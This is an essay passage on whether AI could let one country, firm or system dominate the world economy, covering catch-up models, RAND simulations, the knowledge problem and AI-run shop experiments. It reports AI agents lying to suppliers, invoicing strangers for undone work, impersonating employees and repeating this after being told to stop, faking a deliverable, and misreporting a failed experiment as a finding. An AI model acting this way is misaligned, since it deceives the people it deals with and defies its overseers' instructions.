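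*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower in AI, makes a distinction that helps clarify the disagreement. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, while catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Copying shortens the catch-up time, so a follower that is six months behind might need only two months to reach the leader's present position. But the leader will keep advancing during those two months, which could be a long time at Kokotajlo's speeds. Partial copying doesn't preserve the balance either. In the example with starting sizes of 60 and 40, a follower that always grew at half the leader's rate would be down to 6% of output by year 99.

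Davidson's argument is stronger at the speeds measured so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was progress at about twice the earlier pace, and at that pace human engineers can still learn useful things from a rival's product. Kokotajlo's argument becomes strong if progress is tens of times faster and the follower can neither buy nor build comparable AI. Davidson adds that rapid software progress must eventually slow down, and the follower's AI will then catch up. If the physical economy still has years of rapid growth ahead, the follower may have time to catch up there too.

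### Limits to growth and the resources of space

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives reasons to expect that if AI improves AI, progress would accelerate only for a time. Each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, so the growth rate would eventually stop rising and growth would become exponential again, though perhaps extremely fast. Later, progress would slow as the technology approached a limit.

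If whole economies went through the same phases, a leader would gain share only in the first phase. During the exponential phase, a leader 128 times as large as its follower would stay 128 times as large. The leader might dominate for decades, but once it reached the limits of technology, the follower would catch up, as Davidson himself expects.

A country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone who depended on the Earth alone. A country that had 90% of world output when this became possible might claim 90% of the energy in the solar system, and other countries could not catch up later by copying its technology, because the energy would already be taken. Davidson is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first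 place. If a country with 60% of output took 60% of the new resources, its share would stay the same. To become dominant, it would have to take a larger share than that, perhaps by arriving first and keeping others out.

Other countries would have strong reasons to stop the leader while they still could. In Forethought's January 2026 interview *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the possibility that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Davidson's original essay sets military action aside. This is a large omission, because a nuclear-armed state that expected to become irrelevant could act before that happened.

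### Whether one company could do it

A country that grew to produce most of the world's output might still have thousands of independent firms and several AI suppliers, in which case no single AI system would control that output. A single company is less likely to grow that large, but if one did, that would lead directly to control by a single system.

Davidson supposes that a company has somehow obtained a monopoly on the best AI. The company would then control nearly all the world's capacity for mental work, counting quality as well as quantity, but production also needs physical capital such as machines, buildings and vehicles. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of this capital, four times its annual output. No company could buy that much, so the company would have to build machines that built more machines before a competitor developed similar AI.

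Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. If its capital doubles every year, it ends with about $1.7 trillion, and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. The starting sum matters much less than the speed of growth. Even a company that started with $10 trillion would have to double its capital about every seven weeks to reach $400 trillion in nine months.

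Industry grows much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Makers of humanoid robots could increase output about thirtyfold, to roughly 500,000 a year, before they ran short of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force. To expand beyond current trends, they would also have to wait for new factories. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tentatively estimates that with existing physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

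Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in AI Frontiers, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that an economy without human labour could double its machinery roughly every year if it concentrated on the industries that matter most for reproducing that machinery. Binder calculates this from government tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. So automating present methods is enough to get a company to the $1.7 trillion case, but monthly doubling would require physical technology that doesn't exist yet.

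Davidson originally bet against the company for this reason, but later revised his essay. He had counted the nine months from when AI first matched human workers. He now thinks the count should start after a rapid burst in which AI improves its own software, because competitors can't match the company until they have been through the same burst. After that burst, the company would have far more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. In the discussion he sketched a scenario with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of one month. At that pace, the capital would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, so the doublings would have to become much faster. He still bet against the company, but with less confidence.

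Kokotajlo thought that such a company might well succeed. It could sell software and other products, spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour, and build up its own industry until it no longer needed to sell anything. Davidson objected that firms like ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo expected the company to get round them by theft, takeover or large payments to their suppliers. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the company might sabotage other AI projects, which would leave ASML with no other developer to wait for.

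A company has one advantage over a country because it can decline any sale that would help others copy it, whereas a government has to restrain many firms that want to sell. But a company has no army, and its factories stand on some government's territory. That government could tax it, regulate it or take it over, and would have strong reasons to do so once the company's industry began to look like military power. The argument that a single company could produce most of the world's output therefore depends on very fast physical growth and a government that does nothing or takes the company's side.

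### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson's formula makes growth depend on size and leaves copying as a separate question. Sytsma (2026) puts both into one model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Britain's lead in machinery never became decisive in this sense. In his summary of the report, Sytsma notes that the machinery spread to other countries despite active efforts to stop it, and he asks what would have to be different for AI.

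The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their technology (T), in how widely they deploy AI (D), and in the hardware available to run it (H). A fourth gap, in income per person (I), follows from the others. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality. Once any temporary head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

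change in T = λT + βD

change in D = ρT - sD - τ(D - H)

change in H = μI - wH

The τ term slows deployment and applies only when deployment has outrun the hardware. In that case H also replaces D in the first equation, since developers learn nothing from AI that nobody can run. The terms with s and w represent how gaps in deployment and hardware tend to close. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how much of any extra income goes into more hardware.

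The outcome depends mostly on λ, the annual growth rate of the technology gap between the leader and the follower. If λ is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and a value of -0.14 halves the gap in about five years. If λ is positive, self-improving AI could lead to dominance, because the leader uses its AI to build better AI faster than the follower can copy it, and the gap grows faster as it gets larger.

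The lead can also grow when λ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when βρ exceeds |λ|s, which means that wide use improves the technology, and better technology widens use, faster than both gaps close. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9, λ is -0.2 and s is 0.2. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and |λ|s is only 0.04. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, λ is -0.25 and s is 0.25, so βρ is 0.005, |λ|s is 0.0625, and the lead fades.

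If hardware is scarce, income becomes the main driver of the lead. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. The shortage can then protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to keep up. The lead grows if βμ is greater than |λ|(w - μ). Sytsma considers values of μ from a few tenths of a percent of world output, roughly today's spending on cloud computing, to 10%, which would be a wartime effort.

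He also compares economies where investment responds immediately to higher productivity with economies where it responds slowly. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not stop it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gaps closed in about a fifth of runs. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20 in 45.8% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62.0% with a 24-month one. When investment responded slowly, the figures were 38.8% and 58.4%. If the blocs had equal populations, a hundredfold gap would give the leader 99% of their combined output. If they started with equal incomes per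 person, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap within 20 years.

In the remaining runs the lead kept growing but was still far from hundredfold after 20 years, when the leader was on average only about 30% richer. The length of the head start had little effect on whether the blocs diverged but a strong effect on how far apart they ended up.

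These results are shares of the combinations of assumptions that Sytsma tested, so they don't mean there is a 50% chance of extreme dominance. They also depend on the ranges he chose. He drew λ evenly from between -0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive λ means that self-improving AI outpaces copying, and in this model the lead then always grows, so at most three-eighths of the runs could have converged. If he had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had a positive λ.

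The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess that depends on other guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that six months of AI software progress has the same effect as doubling compute. He assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. He had no evidence for β and ρ and used the full range from 0 to 1 for both.

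Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ, which was nearly four-fifths of all the runs with self-improving AI. The other 82 had a negative λ, about one in twenty of the runs where copying was the stronger force. In 80 of those 82, the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware. Wide deployment rarely produced such a gap alone, because growing use soon ran into a shortage of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. Dominance without self-improving AI is therefore possible in the model but uncommon. The model can't settle the dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo, because Sytsma has to assume whether copying keeps up.

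Some of Sytsma's simplifying assumptions favour the leader. He assumes that AI can replace all human labour, that the two blocs don't trade goods, that there are no other countries, and that catching up doesn't get easier as the gap widens. He notes that if catching up did get easier, the lead would often level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit. He also assumes that people keep control of their AI systems, so the model doesn't cover the case where a system has no effective owner.

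Sytsma then reran the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In its strongest form, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of runs with it. The other policy keeps the leader's products out of other countries' markets. Even in its strongest form, it prevented the gap in only 19% of runs without self-improving AI and 1% of runs with it.

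With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, and far fewer if it began late. Sytsma concludes that weak measures taken early are more effective than strong measures taken late, but his results support this less well for AI that doesn't improve itself. In those cases, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented 93% of hundredfold gaps, while weak denial prevented only 30%.

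In the model, the policies cost the follower nothing and the leader doesn't retaliate. But a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income per person probably couldn't cut that rival off from chips unless it controlled something the rival couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML. A follower without such a supplier would have to act well before the gap was fivefold, when it would also be much less sure that the lead would last.

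## Whether one system could manage a whole economy

A company or country that owned most of the world's factories would still have to run them. Each month it would have to decide how much steel to make, which mill should make it, and whether the kettle factory or the shipyard should get it. Market economies leave these decisions to millions of people who watch prices and know their own trade. Economists have argued for a century over whether a single decision-maker could do as well, and AI has changed some of the facts they were arguing about.

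### The knowledge problem

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that under socialism the state owns all the machines and buildings, so nobody trades them and they have no market prices. Without prices, he said, a planner can't tell which use of a machine is worth most. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Producers would follow the board's prices and targets, and consumers would still choose what to buy.

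Friedrich Hayek answered the advocates of central planning in 1945 with what economists now call the knowledge problem. An economy depends heavily on local knowledge, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey or which warehouse has spare stock when supplies stop. Much of this knowledge can't be passed to a central planner, because people often can't put it into words and it may be out of date by the time a report arrives. Hayek added that no single mind could process it all even if it could be passed on, and concluded that the person on the spot has to decide. The argument doesn't assume that the planner is selfish or foolish, so it applies to a well-meaning AI as much as to a dictator.

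But Hayek was writing about human minds. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how much of his argument still holds if AI can record local knowledge cheaply and process far more of it than a person can.

### When central ownership wins

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for instance the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Either head office owns both cafés' ovens, or each manager owns her own. Everyone then decides how much effort to put into tasks such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so a manager's incentive depends partly on what she could earn if she fell out with the others.

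Head office and the two managers share the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each the average amount their arrival would add if the three arrived in random order. A manager arrives last in a third of the possible orders, when head office and the other manager are already there. In a sixth, she finds only head office. In the other half, she arrives before head office and is treated as being on her own, because the model doesn't let the managers do business without it.

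Let v be what a little extra effort by a manager adds when she and head office have only her own café's ovens. If head office also has the other café's ovens and directs them together, the same effort adds gv, where g is the gain from coordination. If she works alone with her own ovens, it adds av, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she can achieve without head office. Under central ownership she has no ovens when she is alone, so that part of her reward disappears. The complete business is the same either way. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if

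g/6 > 1/6 + a/2

which is the same as g > 1 + 3a. If a manager can achieve a fifth as much alone as with head office, a is 0.2, and coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Head office never has a weaker incentive when it owns the ovens, so central ownership can also win somewhat below this threshold.

In Hayek's case, only the manager can have the local knowledge, and the ovens are useless without it. Head office then gains nothing by owning the ovens, while the manager loses what she could have earned alone, so local ownership is always better. If AI turns the manager's knowledge into data, head office can own both the data and the ovens, and the threshold of 1 + 3a applies again.

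To represent limited processing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that there are N assets and that the centre can process only K of them. Central ownership now wins if

g > (N/K)(1 + a(N+1)/(N-1))

If there are 100 cafés and a is still 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2. A head office that can process 10 cafés then needs a coordination gain of about 12, which is hard to imagine. One that can process 50 needs 2.4, and one that can process all 100 needs only 1.2. The required gain falls as K rises as a share of N, so faster computers don't help the centre if the economy becomes complicated just as quickly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that this could happen, since AI agents would create new situations for the centre to deal with.

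The factor N/K somewhat overstates the difficulty of central control, because it assumes that head office takes the ovens from all 100 managers even if it can coordinate only 10 cafés. A sensible owner would leave the other 90 alone. But the model makes central control look too easy by assuming that the gain g is the same for any combination of assets. That is reasonable for two branches of one chain, but a café and a shipyard have very little to coordinate. The model is therefore better at explaining why chains grow than why one owner should own everything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate g or a, so they can give the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

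Mises's objection also still applies. A café chain plans its own operations, but it buys flour and rents premises at prices set by other people's bids. A system that owned all the mills and buildings would have to work out for itself what each was worth. It might watch for shortages and surpluses, much as Lange's board would have done, and households' purchases would still show what people wanted. But no existing firm has had to value everything it uses without outside prices.

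### Moving knowledge to the centre

Some local knowledge is already easy to centralize. Software can read paper records, and models can learn unspoken skills from transcripts of experts at work. Models can also find patterns nobody knew about, for instance in fraud. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office, with detailed data from its tills, may now know more about local demand for peppermint ice cream than a shopkeeper once did.

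AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. An independent café with a good AI system could have the purchasing and forecasting skills that only a chain's head office used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect centralisation to remain more attractive wherever decisions depend heavily on one another.

### Copies that share an aim

In the model, a café manager works harder when she owns the ovens. An AI system that wanted whatever its owner wanted wouldn't need that incentive. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) builds a broader argument on this difference.

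Companies in many industries benefit from size, yet they tend to stop growing at a certain point. Dai attributes this to the costs of coordinating people, which rise faster than the number of people. Employees have their own aims, so a company has to monitor them, and managers hide bad news or pursue promotion in ways that hurt the company. If copies of one AI did all the work and shared the chief executive's aims, most of these costs would disappear, and the company could keep growing. On efficiency grounds, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything.

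Part of the gain would come from internal prices. Suppose the only cost of making a kettle is $4 of steel, and the number of kettles sold each day is 20 minus the price in dollars. If one monopolist makes the steel and another makes the kettles, each adds its own margin. The kettle maker pays $12 for the steel and charges $16 a kettle, and customers buy four a day. A merged company would count the steel at its true cost of $4, charge $12 a kettle and sell eight a day. Its daily profit would be $64, compared with $48 for the two separate companies combined.

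Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reach a similar view from the economics of the firm. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profit gives firms a strong reason to expand without limit, and economists have since attributed the limits on their growth mostly to the difficulty of coordination. Hadfield and Koh argue that this difficulty seems specific to people. People can't pass on everything they know, and most would rather not work, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and need not dislike work. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each active in many industries.

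An economy run by a few large firms still has several centres of control. Dai claims that a country that put its whole economy under one AI could outcompete countries "not willing to do this", unless they had some other advantage. If two countries with comparable AI both did this, both would produce more, but neither would gain on the other. They might produce still more by merging, but one government would have to give up control. The argument therefore supports a single owner only if the others lack comparable AI, which depends on how much better one supplier's AI can become than its rivals'.

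AI could also make it cheaper for separate firms to deal with each other. A firm has a reason to make its own parts only if that is easier than buying them, and AI may make both easier. Hadfield and Koh mention programs that can read each other's source code and so make commitments that people can't. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment, AI agents posted goods for sale, bargained and closed deals for staff without consulting them. If agents like these can find the efficient bargain between a steel mill and a kettle factory, the two have less reason to merge. Firms might still want to merge for monopoly profit, but a government can forbid that kind of merger more easily than one that makes everybody richer.

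### What retail chains show

Head offices began taking over local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer numbers. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. From 1987 Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite, and by 1991 its system was generating each store's replenishment orders automatically, while central managers chose what each store stocked.

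Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share held by the four largest firms in an industry rose by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points after the late 1990s. Firms that invested more in information technology grew more, mostly in sales and much less in staff.

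The model predicts these trends, but other things could also have produced them, including cheap imports, private-equity buyouts and weak competition policy. The trends are also slow. After half a century of computers, satellites and central planning by head offices, the four leading American retailers together had less than half of the market and still competed with one another. Mrs. Fields and Walmart do refute a strong version of Hayek's claim, since both centralised decisions that people had thought a shop manager had to make. But a chain chooses businesses that suit central control. Biscuit shops are nearly identical, and the chain needn't open one in a place where it would have to be different.

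### Businesses run by AI

Since 2025 several groups have let AI systems run small businesses, which tests more directly whether AI can do the manager's job. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock and prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

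The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic used newer models in the next phase and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although staff still had to rescue the model from bad deals, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the model follow a checking procedure before it quoted a price.

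Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, that allows models to be compared under the same conditions. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, so the leading model made about a quarter of that. Progress has been quick but uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the Grok series went from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor.

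Several of these models gave suppliers false information. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that the old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. Dai's argument assumes that copies in one company would be honest with each other. The test doesn't contradict this, since the suppliers were outsiders. But if an owner judged the copy that ran a steel mill by the mill's results, the copy might well mislead the centre too, as factory managers did under human planners.

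Real businesses run by AI have done worse than the simulation. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also got schedules wrong and placed large orders the shop didn't need. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written.

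Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first week of ordering, when it bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

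Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that by May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. In November the café was still unprofitable. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). A human manager's wages would also exceed the takings of a café with ten sales a day, so the losses reflect the lack of customers more than the price of AI. A chain could spread some of the cost of a central system over many branches.

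Mona's mistakes match the two parts of the knowledge problem surprisingly well. Everyone in the kitchen knew there was no stove, but Mona did not have that information. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), thinks that old orders had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, which would make this a shortage of processing capacity. Neither failure looks permanent. One sentence would have given Mona the missing information about the stove, and a stock list that it had to check would have prevented many of the repeat orders, much as procedures helped in Anthropic's shop.

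Starting a business is a different test, because nobody knows yet what customers want. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $3,200, mostly on their own running costs. One model sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices.

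In December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested the idea again with newer models and stricter rules. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The conditions included a ban on unsolicited messages and human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The 15 businesses made 12 sales and lost about $2,700 in total. OpenAI's model made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent the least.

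Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and neither experiment had a human comparison group. None of these tests involved anything like a steel mill, and most used general-purpose models without special business training. They are therefore weak evidence about what AI could manage in ten years, but better evidence about late 2026, when models that could prove famous theorems still couldn't reliably run a shop without help. Success in mathematics is a poor guide to economic management, because a mathematical problem can usually be written down in full.

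### Judgement on the spot

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several kinds of knowledge that may be hard to centralise. People are still better than AI at reading faces, and they often cope better with rare cases with little data. Some tastes are too individual to predict well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. Local decisions may also keep an advantage in a crisis or a period of rapid change, when past data is a poor guide.

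Delay is a harder limit. A signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to steer itself, and on Earth a share-trading program or a military drone may need to react in thousandths of a second. Delay is a reason to make decisions locally, but ownership can still be central. A copy of the system in every mill can act immediately, and control stays in one place as long as the copies have the same aims.

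It is much less certain that the copies would keep the same aims. Employment contracts can't cover every situation, and employees fill the gaps with shared norms and concern for their future with the firm. Hadfield and Koh compare this with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation either, so they can't be sure what aims the finished system has. Copies with narrow targets, such as the number of customers served, might also work against one another. The owner would then need monitors, rules and penalties again, and Dai's saving would shrink.

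In one small example, Project Vend, Anthropic appointed a second AI agent as chief executive over the AI shopkeeper to impose discipline. The chief executive refused over a hundred requests to treat customers generously but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its chief executive. The two agents had the same aims in Dai's sense and cooperated readily, but they were equally lenient with customers.

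### When every decision comes from one model

That weakness could become dangerous in a whole economy. Suppose 1,000 factories each forecast demand with a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error in the total is only about 0.3%. If all the factories make the same error, the total is wrong by 10%. In general, with n factories, a typical individual error of s and a correlation of r between any two of them, the error in the average is

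s × √(r + (1 - r)/n)

Even a correlation of 0.2 gives an error of about 4.5%, and adding more factories hardly reduces it.

Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's, because firms would use copies of the same agent. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of share value vanished in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. They don't measure the correlation between AI agents, and human managers also make mistakes together, as in property bubbles, so nobody yet knows how much worse an economy run by one model would be. Still, the mechanism is sound, and Project Vend provides an example. A member of staff proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive were both ready to agree when another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans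 trading in onion futures. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they were the same underlying model.

Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI agents shop for people and all misread their wishes in the same way, prices no longer reflect what people want. A planner that set production by those purchases would repeat the error, and its data would show neither a shortage nor a surplus. Like Bostrom's singleton, a system managing the whole economy would have no rival to overtake it if it made such a mistake.

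The owner could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by training several different models and having them check each other. It could also try different methods in different regions. Both would lose some of the coordination that made one system attractive, and checking does little good unless the checker can overrule the system. A cautious owner would therefore end up with a less unified system than copies of one AI controlling everything. Shared mistakes seem a better objection to a single system than Hayek's original one, because more data and faster computers don't remove them.

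### Decisions the law reserves for people

Law can also keep decisions separate when combining them would be cheaper. Competition law can block mergers, and privacy law can stop a company from pooling its data. Licensing rules require human doctors, pilots and engineers to make or approve certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people may want a human judge or coach even where the law doesn't require one.

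The experiments have already run into such limits. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out. In Stockholm, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person sooner. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after Andon Labs told Mona to stop, it did the same thing again under another colleague's name.

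Requiring a person to approve a decision protects her influence only if she can understand the decision and refuse it. An engineer who must approve a thousand AI designs a day can do neither. Rules that keep ownership separate are more robust, because a rival firm doesn't need to understand a system's plans to offer that system's customers something else. Both kinds of rule last only as long as governments are willing and able to enforce them against whoever owns the system.

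## How much human work AI can already do

People would lose the ability to compete with AI only if it did nearly all the paid work they could do, at a price too low for them to live on. Scores on isolated tasks aren't enough to tell how close AI is to that, because an employer also needs to know what the finished work costs, how often it goes wrong and who has to check it.

### What a fair comparison would measure

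Suppose a person charges h for a job. An employer could try AI first at a cost of c, pay k for someone to check the result, and hire the person only if the result is unacceptable. If AI succeeds with probability p, trying it first saves money when

p × h > c + k

If a person charges $600 for a job, and an AI attempt costs $20 plus $40 for checking, trying AI first saves money on average once it succeeds more than one time in ten. At that success rate, the person still does nine jobs out of ten. AI replaces the person completely only when it succeeds almost every time. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that delay costs nothing, so it makes AI look better than it is.

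Long jobs need high reliability at each step. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. A good test of how much human work AI can do therefore uses whole jobs.

### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index comes close to this standard. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the projects at $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The AI succeeds at a project if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

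When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. At that rate, p × h for an average project is about $95. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, so a client who spent the full amount would have saved money on average by hiring a freelancer straight away. A client who knew which projects suited AI could do much better than the average. The length of a project doesn't help identify suitable projects, because success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes but couldn't transcribe music.

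Checking AI work also takes a lot of effort. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of the projects done by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have been produced from a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. A judge had to open the model file to see that the model was crude.

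Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's own test, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Experts compare a document, spreadsheet or presentation made by an AI with one made by a professional, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By December GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025). These results are a year old, and models have improved since.

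The same GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since a language model can write a report from supplied material more easily than it can produce a finished animation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that both tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

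Epoch AI tried to capture more of a task's context by testing models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Staff graded the work against the standard they expect of each other.

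In the October round, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then mistakenly reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities.

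*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, and it is biased against AI because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

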